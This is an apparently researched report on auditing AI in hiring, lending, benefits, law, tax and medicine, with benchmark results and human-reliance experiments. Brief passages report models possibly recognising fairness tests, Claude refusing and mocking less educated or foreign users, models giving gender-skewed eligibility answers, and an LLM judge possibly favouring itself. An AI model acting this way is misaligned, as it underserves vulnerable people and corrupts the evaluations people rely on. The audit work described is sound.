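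When résumés were identical except for the names or the hobbies, the models ranked all the candidates equally. Equal ranks are the correct answer for equally qualified people, so they aren't evidence of a hidden racial preference. But an employer rarely receives four copies of the same résumé, so these ties don't show how the models would rank real applicants.

The answers also came after the decision, in a separate conversation, so they show that a model can identify a test when asked, but not that it noticed the test earlier or changed its behaviour as a result. To test whether suspicion changes behaviour, researchers would have to vary whether the model suspects a test while keeping the applications the same.

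Many audits submit one application at a time, and models may be less likely to recognize these as tests. When models described such requests in their own words, none called them fairness tests. An application that states the person's race may be easier to recognize as a test, as Claude 3 Opus's objections in the mortgage experiment suggest.

### Designing a more reliable audit

A bank that wants to test its mortgage model could follow these rules:

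1. Use the real prompt, including the bank's lending policy and any instruction about fairness. Signal race in the ways that real files do, and repeat the test after changing the model or the prompt.
2. Test every format the bank will use. If the model recommends approvals, sets interest rates and ranks applications for review, a good result on one doesn't clear the others.
3. Randomise the order of applications in a ranking, and give each group the same mix of strong and weak files. Vohra and Ravikiran broke this rule by accident in a follow-up experiment. Black names appeared on weaker résumés, which produced a false racial gap of 0.32 rating points. It vanished when they compared the same résumés.
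4. Submit each version several times, even with the model's random variation turned off. Morla and colleagues sent one such model three identical requests and got two different decisions. For an audit like theirs, they recommend at least 36 applications with three runs per version.
5. Plant a disparity about as large as the smallest one that would matter. If that is 2 percentage points, the bank could take a copy of the results, change approvals to refusals for 2% of the Black applicants, and check that its analysis finds the difference. Morla and colleagues planted a 25-point penalty, which is too large to show whether their test could find the 2-point gaps they reported.
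6. State the detection floor alongside the result. Suppose the bank tests 300 pairs of applications and 3.8% of the pairs get different decisions. By the formula for paired tests, it can reliably detect only a gap of about 3.1 points, so finding nothing wouldn't rule out a gap of 2.

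## Expert-written tests on benefits, law and tax

A tester needs questions with known answers to catch a chatbot that gives everyone the wrong income limit for food benefits. Paired experiments miss this error because everyone gets the same answer. In benefits, tax and law, the people who know the answers are mostly caseworkers, accountants and lawyers, so they have to write the test or at least check it.

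### How to write a test of the rules

Propel's *Building a SNAP LLM eval* describes the process from the beginning. Propel builds software for people on SNAP (the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program), the largest American food-benefit scheme.

Before writing any code, someone at Propel who knew the rules asked many models a wide range of questions and took notes on the answers. The aim was to find questions that people really ask and that models get wrong in harmful ways. One favourite was "Can I get SNAP if I have $10,000 in the bank?" People who have just lost a job often need to know this, and a wrong "no" may stop an eligible person from applying.

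The tester then has to specify the place and the date. Federal policy limits how much a household on SNAP can have in savings, but most states have stopped applying the limit to most applicants. Propel therefore wrote two versions of its question about an unemployed person with $10,000, one set in Texas and the other in California. The right answer is no in Texas and yes in California. The date matters because the federal limit changes. Propel gave it as $2,750 in early 2025, or $4,250 for a household with an elderly or disabled member. A few months later, Propel's *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions* gave $3,000 and $4,500.

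Writing the answer key takes most of the expertise. Ideally, two experts answer each question separately, cite the rule they relied on and settle any disagreement. AI can help with drafting, but it doesn't replace the experts. Abdurahaman and colleagues tried to generate test items about policy reports automatically and had to correct the output substantially.

Sometimes the right answer is "it depends". A person on SNAP who gets a new job may have to report the income immediately, after the first paycheck or much later. If she lives in California and her paperwork lists her income reporting threshold as "N/A", she can wait until her next regular report or renewal. Only one of the seven models that Propel tried, OpenAI's o1, got that version of the question right.

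Propel grades answers using yes-or-no questions, multiple choice, searches for particular words, human review and LLM judges, which are language models that grade another model's answers. Word searches are easy to run but can pass wrong answers. If the maximum benefit for one person is $292, a search for "$292" will pass an answer that gives this as the maximum for a family of four. For longer answers, experts usually write a rubric, as physicians did for HealthBench Professional. The rubric should reward usefulness as well as accuracy, because an answer can be correct but unhelpful, such as one that says only a state official can decide who is eligible.

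Finally, the tester reports results by topic, with the number of questions in each, and rechecks the answers whenever the rules change. On Propel's first 25 questions, models scored from 48% for GPT-4o mini to 80% for two Gemini models. Because each question was worth 4 percentage points, small differences between models meant little.

### 22,000 questions about British public services

Experts write questions slowly, so Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) used a language model for *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*. They collected 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the British government's website. For each page, Qwen 2.5 72B wrote questions that various invented people might ask, in the style of posts on forums such as Reddit, and answered them. The test, CitizenQuery-UK, has 22,066 questions on subjects such as benefits, tax, immigration and childcare. Three people checked a sample of 100.

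To grade an answer, a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, splits it into separate claims. It then checks whether the reference answer supports each one. If *K* is the number of facts in the reference answer, the score is:

- Precision = supported claims ÷ all claims
- Capped recall = supported claims ÷ *K*, or 1 if the result is greater than 1
- F1@K = 2 × precision × capped recall ÷ (precision + capped recall)

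Suppose a woman who has just started a business asks about her first tax return. The reference answer contains five facts: she must register by 5 October, file a paper return by 31 October or an online return by 31 January, and pay by 31 January, and the penalty for filing late is £100. A model makes eight claims, and the reference supports four of them. Precision is 4 ÷ 8, or 0.5, and capped recall is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. F1@K is 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ 1.3, or about 0.62.

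Suppose one of the unsupported claims is that she can pay as late as 30 April. If she believes it, she will pay late and owe interest. The score would still be 0.62 if the model had instead given the wrong year for the founding of the tax office, or if all four unsupported claims were true but missing from the reference answer. A tester who wants to measure harm therefore has to count the errors that would make someone lose money or a benefit separately from the rest.

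Majithia and colleagues tested eleven models. The table shows the results when the models had no example answers to imitate. The four ChatGPT models answered 500 questions each, while the others answered 7,355.

| Model | Average F1@K | Median F1@K | Declined to answer | Extra claims compared with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.4% | 16.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.2% | 6.7 |
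| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.7% | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.0% | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.8% | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.2% | 14.2 |
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.2% | 14.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.2% | 11.8 |
| ChatGPT 4.1 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.6% | 7.5 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.4% | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.4% | 5.7 |

Half of ChatGPT 5.2's answers scored above 0.95, but its average was 0.81, so a minority must have scored very badly. A member of the public could not easily tell whether she had received a good answer or a bad one.

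The models almost never abstained (declined to answer). The software that detected abstentions wrongly flagged about 0.7% of proper answers, so most of the rates in the table are indistinguishable from zero. The Open Data Institute, where some of the researchers work, argues that no advice is better than bad advice. But the test also counts a reply as an abstention if it only points out a mistaken assumption, and pointing that out is the most useful reply when someone asks how to claim a benefit that no longer exists.

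The scores are less reliable than the size of the test suggests. Qwen generated the reference answers, and the researchers assume that each one represents the government page perfectly. If Qwen misread a page, a model that read it correctly loses marks. Llama-3.1-8B judged the answers but was also one of the models tested, and it came third, ahead of much larger models. Majithia and colleagues acknowledge that it may have favoured its own answers. They report that its verdicts closely matched human ones in a sample of 100 outputs, but they don't give an agreement rate.

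They also say that F1@K penalises repetition and excessive length, but the formula often doesn't. It counts supported claims, not the reference facts an answer covers. An answer that repeats one correct fact five times would get a perfect score against a reference with five facts, unless the software removed the duplicates.

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the top score, 0.87, and made about 17 more claims per answer than the reference contained. If a typical reference has ten facts, about 21 of Claude's 27 claims would have to count as supported to reach that score. Ten facts are unlikely to support 21 different claims, so either many of the claims overlapped or the judge was lenient.

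The British government has been testing a chatbot called GOV.UK Chat, which a later section covers. CitizenQuery-UK could help the chatbot's developers find suspicious answers for an expert to check, but it isn't good enough for them to use in choosing the model.

### Food benefits in the United States

*Public Benefits Bench* (2026) has far fewer questions but much better reference answers. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, developed it with Code for America and the Center for Civic Futures, according to the company's *Vals Public Sector*. The benchmark has 459 SNAP scenarios from every state and two territories. SNAP policy experts validated the rubrics, which contain 2,931 criteria, or about six per scenario. Published scores use 230 of the scenarios and give the share of criteria a model meets.

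In one scenario, a client asks whether a one-time work bonus affects SNAP eligibility in Indiana. Another model, GPT-5.5, plays the client and can provide details such as the size of the bonus. Claude Opus 4.7 then grades the conversation. Vals AI tested each model on single answers and conversations, each with and without web search.

In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 71.7% with both a conversation and web search and 63.4% with neither. Claude Opus 4.8 came second with 62.1%. Vals AI concluded that people using the best model would still get incorrect answers nearly 30% of the time. This overstates how often answers are wrong, because a reply can fail a criterion by leaving out a helpful warning, without saying anything false.

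Vals AI has since archived this version as "saturated", although the top score was only 71.7%. Claude Opus 5 led its replacement, version 1.1, on 12 October 2026 with 76.9%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.9% and a model called Wonder Full with 73.8%. Those gaps are small for a test of 230 questions. Newer models don't always do better. GPT-6 Sol scored 56.6%, about 10 points less than GPT-5.6 Sol.

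Vals AI ran the same twelve models through all four conditions in both versions. Their average scores were:

| Condition | June version | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 41.1% | 28.2% |
| Single answer with web search | 48.0% | 32.7% |
| Conversation | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| Conversation with web search | 55.0% | 58.4% |

In the June version, a conversation added 7.6 points and web search added 6.9. In version 1.1, a conversation added 24.5 points and web search only 4.5. Vals AI doesn't explain the change. Both versions suggest that each feature helps on average, but the size of the benefit depends on details of the test. Web search also lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for single answers in the June version, from 47.4% to 41.8%.

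Vals AI says conversation helps because models ask follow-up questions, as a good caseworker would, but its sample conversation gives some reason to doubt this. In it, a simulated client asks how long her remaining benefits will stay on her card after she stops being eligible in Missouri. The model doesn't ask her anything, and she is the one who asks follow-up questions, in five sets, including which rule Missouri uses and how she will receive notice before the state removes her benefits.

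Her instructions had mentioned both topics and included the answer to the first, that Missouri removes benefits 274 days after issuing them, whether or not she uses the card. A real client wouldn't know any of this. If other simulated clients have similar instructions, some of the gain may come from well-informed clients prompting models to cover what the rubric rewards.

In the same conversation, the model's reply got a low score, meeting three of the five criteria (60%), even though its advice was safe. The model wrote that it couldn't determine which of two federal options Missouri had chosen, partly because the state's policy memos are password-protected. It advised the client to spend each deposit within nine months, which protects her under either option. State agencies could raise such scores by publishing their manuals, as Vals AI recommends.

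Even the best model, Claude Opus 5, is hard to use in practice because it took about 30 minutes of working time per question. But waits on state phone lines often exceed an hour.

### How far to trust the judge

Vals AI checked its judge, Claude Opus 4.7, against SNAP experts on 124 criteria. They agreed on 100, or 81%. The judge failed 15 criteria that the experts passed and passed 7 that the experts failed. If this pattern holds across the test, the published scores are about 6 points too low. But the check covered only 20 outputs, all from GPT-5.5. The judge might grade Claude models more leniently, and they took four of the top five places in October.

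Raw agreement makes a judge look better than it is, because two graders who pass most answers will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Vals AI gives a full breakdown for 122 of the criteria. Observed agreement is 82%, and chance would produce about 54%, so kappa is 0.28 ÷ 0.46, or 0.61. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025), which tested 22 models on financial tasks, reports a higher kappa of 0.74 between its panel of LLM judges and experts. Neither level of agreement is high enough to rely on the judge in a dispute about one answer. Averaging over hundreds of answers largely cancels out a judge's random mistakes but not a consistent bias.

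### Weak topics and rapid improvement

In version 1.1, the models scored lowest on denied applications, averaging 41.2%, and fraud, averaging 41.5%. But the test set has only three questions about denials and six about fraud, so these averages are as uncertain as the results for small groups of people. The averages are more reliable for income, at 54.8% on 43 questions, and for who counts as part of a household, at 55.1% on 22 questions.

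SNAP experts who reviewed the results saw three common causes of failure. Some answers depend on what a local office does, such as how it reschedules a missed interview, and the office may not publish this. Others depend on recent changes in the law, such as new restrictions on immigrants. The rest require the model to combine several rules, for example when someone with a self-employed partner asks which expenses she can deduct.

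Models can still improve quickly on a hard question. In August and September 2025, Propel asked 44 models from roughly the previous 18 months whether someone with $10,000 in the bank could get SNAP. GPT-3.5 replied that the savings might make the person ineligible, which would wrongly discourage most applicants in 37 states and Washington, D.C. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and several other recent models explained that eligibility depends on the state and listed the 13 states that still apply a limit. Some noted that Nebraska's limit is $25,000, so the person could qualify there.

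This is only one question, and Propel used Claude Opus 4.1 to help analyse the answers, including the model's own. Future models may also learn the answer from Propel's article, which would make the question a worse test of how accurately they answer questions about SNAP. But the improvement is large enough to show that an agency shouldn't rely on a test of last year's models, whether the result was good or bad.

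### Legal research tools

Early language models were unreliable on legal questions. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study that asked public models about federal court cases. The models hallucinated, or made things up, at rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2.

Legal publishers responded with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model looks up documents and then answers from them. A Stanford team led by Magesh tested the publishers' tools and found they still hallucinated more than 17% of the time, according to *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026). That result was published in 2025 and is now mainly of historical interest because the products have changed.

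No good public update exists for the same products. In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared four AI products with lawyers on 200 American legal research questions, with accuracy worth half the score. All four products beat the lawyers but struggled with questions that involved several jurisdictions, according to *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, whose tools the Stanford team had tested, didn't take part. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that another company, vLex, agreed to take part but withdrew before publication. Because companies could choose whether to take part, the results may look better than those of the whole market.

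The most detailed test from 2026 is Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli's *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*. They combined two search methods with four language models to make eight RAG systems. The systems answered 317 questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, or Luxembourg's civil code. An answer counted as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted or failed to support at least one of its claims. Hallucination rates ranged from 8% to 48%, and most of the hallucinated answers had only one such claim.

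A contradicted claim is usually worse than an unsupported one, because an unsupported claim may still be true. With one of the search methods, 36% of GPT-5's answers about the GDPR contained a hallucination, but only 5% contained a contradiction.

Some of the paper's other figures are inconsistent, however. An answer with a contradiction counts as hallucinated by definition, so contradictions can't be more common than hallucinations. Yet Das and colleagues report hallucinations in 8.3% of answers and contradictions in 16.6% for GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, the system with the lowest hallucination rate. They may have compared the answers with different texts for each rate, such as the retrieved documents and the expert's answer. A law firm shouldn't rely on the 8.3% figure.

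The researchers also used 142 questions written by an outside legal expert, many with false premises. One false-premise question in the original set asks how the GDPR makes companies submit their safeguards to a public registry, which it doesn't do. On the expert's GDPR questions, all six systems hallucinated more often when the premise was false. For GPT-5 with keyword search, the rate was 31% on false-premise questions and 16% on general research questions. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* argues that people without a lawyer are especially likely to start from a mistaken premise and to use everyday words for legal concepts. Tests written in lawyers' language will therefore tend to make a public chatbot look safer than it is.

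Checking that a citation exists is a useful start. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every law and precedent mentioned in 189 exam answers by several models. About 67% of the references to precedents were hallucinated, compared with 15% of those to laws. Giving the models the text of the relevant laws reduced the errors. But a model can also cite a real case that doesn't support its point. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that testers should check whether the cited authority justifies the claim, which takes a lawyer much longer.

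### Tax and compliance

There is less public evidence on tax, and each test covers a particular country. *TaxPraBen* (2026) contains about 7,300 examples from Chinese tax practice, which its developers wrote with tax experts. Of the 19 models tested, ERNIE-3.5, Grok 3 and ChatGPT did best overall, while Chinese models had an advantage on Chinese tax terms and policies. *SteuerLLM* (2026) introduced a German test of 115 questions from 18 university exams. Tax-law specialists checked the solutions and marking schemes. An American taxpayer can learn very little from these tests, because a model may calculate German corporation tax correctly and still give last year's American filing deadline.

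Tests of regulatory compliance are moving towards rubrics like those for SNAP. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) tests answers about the EU's AI Act, and each question has its own checklist of what a correct answer must include. The paper also lists related tests of financial regulation and American rules on generic drugs. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* adds conversations in which a user makes harmful requests, and deducts points from 100 as the model's behaviour gets worse. Experts reviewed 10% of the conversations to work out the rules for deductions. This scoring treats serious violations more sensibly than F1@K does, because several harmless answers can't offset a dangerous one.

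### Whether accuracy depends on who asks

The correct answer to a SNAP question can depend on where someone lives, but an AI should be just as likely to answer correctly when the person asking has less education or writes English less well.

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested this with 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Each question followed a short biography of the user, which varied their education, level of English and country. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B all did significantly worse on the misconception questions when the user had little education or wasn't a native English speaker. GPT-4 showed no significant drop on the science questions. Overall, accuracy fell most for users with both disadvantages. Among highly educated users, nationality made little difference,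 except that Claude did worse for Iranians.

Claude also refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. The researchers found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of its refusals to less educated users. Claude declined to answer some Iranian and Russian users on topics such as nuclear power and anatomy, although it answered the same questions for other users.

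The biographies were an artificial way to tell the models who was asking, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that some were caricatures. People rarely describe their schooling to a chatbot, though a chatbot with access to earlier conversations may have similar information. All three models are also old, and no published study seems to have repeated the experiment on current ones, though later studies have tested related questions.

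*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) used about 8,000 real conversations between chatbots and nearly 1,400 people, adding a new question to the end of each. Some questions gave all the facts relevant to an American benefit and asked whether the user was eligible. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B were less likely to tell women and non-binary people than men that they qualified, although gender did not affect eligibility.

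The effects were probably small. The charted differences for yes-or-no questions are at most about 0.1 in log-odds, which would change a 50% chance of a "yes" to about 52% or 53%. The direction also varied by subject, since Llama gave women more favourable legal information than it gave men. Kearney and colleagues measured whether answers were consistent, not correct, so their results don't show which group received more wrong answers. Some users may have stated their gender in the earlier conversation.

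In *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026), a language model translated Chinese users' requests into English at different levels of fluency. The 34 models tested gave worse responses to the less fluent versions. Each extra point for a feature such as vocabulary or organisation, scored on a four-point scale, raised the quality of the response by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of 5. These were writing tasks, such as drafting an email, so the experiment doesn't show that less fluent users get more false statements about the law. An LLM judged the responses, and its ratings correlated only moderately with human ones, at 0.55. But the study is recent and covers many models, and its results are consistent with those of the medical experiments that used hesitant and misspelled messages.

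The legal test by Das and colleagues labels each question as one for a citizen, a public official or a legal expert, but the three groups asked different questions, so the results mix the effect of the asker with the difficulty of the question. With keyword search on the civil code, Llama 3 8B hallucinated in 80% of answers to citizens and 26% of answers to experts, while GPT-5 did so in 3% and 12%. CitizenQuery-UK has the same limitation. It assigns each question to an invented person with a particular age, education and income, but those people don't all ask the same questions.

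The effect of location is also hard to test. In version 1.1 of Public Benefits Bench, average scores by state ranged from about 40% to 85%, but many states had only a handful of questions. Median scores were similar for states that run SNAP themselves (59.9%) and states that leave it to counties or regions (57.9%).

A better test would combine the SNAP rubrics with the paired method. A tester could write the question about the Indiana work bonus in fluent English, in the English of someone who has recently learned it, and in the words of someone who left school early, while keeping the facts and the rubric the same. The messages should come from real applicants where possible, since a language model's imitation of poor English may be as much of a caricature as the biographies were.

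## Experiments with the people who use the answers

If a chatbot gives a caseworker the wrong income limit for food benefits, she may notice the mistake or pass it on to her client. She may also ignore the chatbot when it is right. A model's score on benefits questions therefore doesn't show how many clients would get wrong advice, just as a name-swap test of a hiring model doesn't show whom the employer would interview. To find out, researchers have to give people the model's answers and record what they decide.

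Researchers call accepting a wrong suggestion over-reliance and rejecting a right one under-reliance. Reducing one can increase the other. For example, warning a caseworker that the chatbot makes mistakes might stop her from repeating a false income limit, but it might also lead her to reject a correct one.

### Caseworkers and a scripted chatbot

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Californian nonprofits. These caseworkers advise clients rather than decide SNAP applications. They cover a dozen or more programmes, so few of them can be experts in any one.

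Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules, such as whether an older client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The topics came from errors that auditors had found in real cases. GPT-4 drafted the questions, and at least two SNAP experts verified each answer.

A control group of 31 caseworkers had no help. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had collected answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in advance, and kept the most helpful right answer to each question and, where they had one, the most plausible wrong answer. This let them set how often the suggestions were right, from 24 of the 45 questions (53%) to all of them, so their results should remain useful as models improve.

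| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers | Caseworkers' average accuracy | Gain, pp |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% | – |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% | 8 |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% | 24 |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% | 27 |

The gains levelled off once the chatbot was right about 80% of the time, which Gosciak and colleagues call the "AI underreliance plateau". Caseworkers with the best chatbots scored 76%, but they would have scored about 98% if they had copied every suggestion. Only 17 people were in the middle range, so it is hard to say exactly where the gains slow down, but the 22-point shortfall with the best chatbots is clear. Caseworkers who passed an attention check fell just as far short, so carelessness doesn't explain it.

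The caseworkers couldn't tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. Their estimates of a chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its true accuracy (0.04), and they agreed with accurate and inaccurate chatbots about equally often.

To measure the damage from a wrong suggestion, the researchers looked at the 35 questions that at least some caseworkers saw with one. The last column of this table, calculated from their results, shows how often a chatbot has to be right before it helps more than it harms:

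break-even accuracy = (score alone − score after a wrong suggestion) ÷ (score after a right suggestion − score after a wrong suggestion)

| Questions | Score alone | After a right suggestion | After a wrong suggestion | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% | 36% |

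On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut caseworkers' accuracy from 75% to 30%. Gosciak and colleagues call this a loss of about two-thirds, but it is closer to three-fifths, and the result comes from only four questions. A chatbot that was right 70% of the time would make caseworkers worse at easy questions and much better at hard ones, so their average score would not show the decline on easy questions. In practice, chatbots probably make fewer mistakes on easy questions, which limits the problem.

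The experiment probably overstates how much a chatbot would help at work. The researchers asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, but more than 60% of them normally use Google at least once a day, so the 49% baseline is lower than it would be in an office. The caseworkers also didn't have to phrase the questions themselves. The researchers put 89 of the questions to a real chatbot built for these caseworkers, and it got 85% right with the multiple-choice options and 76% without them. But that chatbot quotes the relevant policy, which the scripted one didn't, so caseworkers may catch its mistakes more easily.

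The groups were also small, with 5 to 19 people at each of the ten levels of accuracy. The study measured whether people answered test questions correctly, but didn't measure whether clients received benefits.

### Members of the public with medical symptoms

Unlike the caseworkers, who were given an answer to the exact question in front of them, patients have to work out what to ask. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues studied this with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom.

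Participants imagined themselves in one of ten scenarios, such as being a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

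The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Chose the right care, working alone | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Named a relevant condition in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65% | 95% | 66% |
| Llama 3 | 49% | 99% | 67% |
| Command R+ | 56% | 91% | 73% |

Participants who used these models did much worse than the models alone. In each of the three groups, at most 34.5% of final answers included a relevant condition, and at most 44.2% identified the right level of care. The control group chose the right level of care about as often and was significantly better at naming a relevant condition.

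The exchange failed partly because participants often left out facts that the model needed. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the first message gave only part of the relevant information. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Participants then failed to make good use of the replies. A relevant condition came up in about two-thirds of the conversations, but final answers included one only about half as often. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. The conditions that participants listed at the end were only slightly better, at 39% correct.

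Two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in their scenario were signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the first had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. The sudden onset is an important clue, but a good doctor would have asked about it, and the other symptoms were alarming enough without it.

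The gap between the models' 95% and the participants' 34.5% may exaggerate the problem. An answer counted as correct if any condition it named was on the doctors' list, which favours answers that list more conditions, and participants named only 1.3 on average. The choice of care is a fairer comparison because everyone had to pick one option. The models alone chose correctly 56% of the time on average, and participants using them about 43%, though the difference for Llama 3 could be due to chance.

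Tests without human participants didn't predict these failures. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on a topic while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results didn't predict which scenarios people would find hard. Public Benefits Bench also uses a simulated client, so its conversation scores may be too high.

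The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better follow-up questions. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether users would benefit. The participants also weren't ill. Someone with gallstones knows where it hurts without having to find it in a written scenario, although pain and fear could make the conversation harder.

Medical training may not solve the problem. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* cites a trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to an LLM did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well alone. The trial included 50 physicians, according to *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024).

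The chatbots may have helped the caseworkers but not the patients partly because the caseworkers' control group had nothing to consult, while the patients' control group had the internet. An agency that wants to know whether a chatbot will improve its service should compare the chatbot with what people use now.

### Recruiters and a biased recommendation

Neither of those experiments was mainly about discrimination, although Gosciak and colleagues checked whether changing a client's age or sex affected the caseworkers' accuracy and found no significant effect. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people correct a racially biased hiring model or copy it.

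Researchers recruited 575 people living in the United States to screen résumés online for 16 occupations, and 528 of them provided usable data. For each job, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian, and these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified. The researchers excluded the 15% of trials in which participants picked him. In the remaining trials, participants had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other, either white or minority.

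Participants first chose without help and then saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias either matched the bias the researchers had measured in three real models or reversed it. The table shows the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager.

| AI's recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Chance that a participant chose more white candidates |
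|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias towards minority candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias towards minority candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants showed no clear racial preference when choosing on their own, but they reproduced a moderate bias in the AI's recommendations almost exactly and followed a severe one about 90% of the time. Even among participants who rated the recommendations as poor, a severe bias towards minority candidates lowered the chance of choosing more white candidates by about 45 percentage points.

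These results don't show that people would follow the AI against their own judgment. The four main candidates were about equally good, so it was reasonable for a participant to use the recommendation to break a tie. Each participant also saw at most three sets of recommendations, each with a different level of bias, so they could hardly have spotted a pattern. A recruiter who saw hundreds might spot one, but only if she tracked the candidates' race. A harder test of over-reliance would have the AI recommend a weaker candidate over a stronger one.

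Some participants took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before screening the résumés. They were up to 13 points more likely than the other participants to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) suggests that employers could include such tests in training. The evidence for this is weak because no direct comparison between the two groups was statistically significant.

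### Human review as a safeguard

European law relies on human review to protect people from biased software. The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, and the AI Act requires human oversight to reduce risks to fundamental rights. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach for the European Commission's research service.

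Researchers recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, either alone or with advice from one of two AI systems. The "generic" system took gender and nationality into account, and strongly favoured men. The "fair" system ignored both traits. The researchers told participants who received advice which system it came from, and warned those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

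The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one, and their oversight did not stop the generic system from causing discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. German and Italian participants tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and they could override the fair system's advice to choose them. Participants' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed in an earlier task, so some may have followed the generic system because they thought it would earn them more. Real recruiters face similar pressure, and participants said in interviews that they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

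These professionals relied on the AI much less than the participants in the résumé experiment seem to have. EU Policy Lab (2024), part of the same research service, reported earlier that they largely ignored its advice. Human review can therefore fail either because reviewers defer to the AI and pass on its bias, or because they overrule it freely and add their own.

Caseworkers who review a chatbot's answers can also introduce more mistakes than they remove. Suppose a chatbot is right on 90 of 100 questions like the 35 that Gosciak and colleagues analysed. Caseworkers would get about 66 of those 90 right, and about 2 of the 10 that the chatbot got wrong. Their total would be about 68, compared with 38 without the chatbot and 90 for the chatbot alone. When the chatbot's suggestion was wrong, caseworkers in the study did no better than random guessing among four or five options.

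This is strong evidence that human review is not a sufficient safeguard, but it doesn't show that organisations should remove the reviewers. HIIG, a German research institute, argues from a case study of lending that human judgment is indispensable in ambiguous cases. A loan officer can call an applicant to ask about a gap in her income, but none of these experiments let people gather new facts. Wilson and colleagues also want to keep people involved, because people are flexible and can be held accountable.

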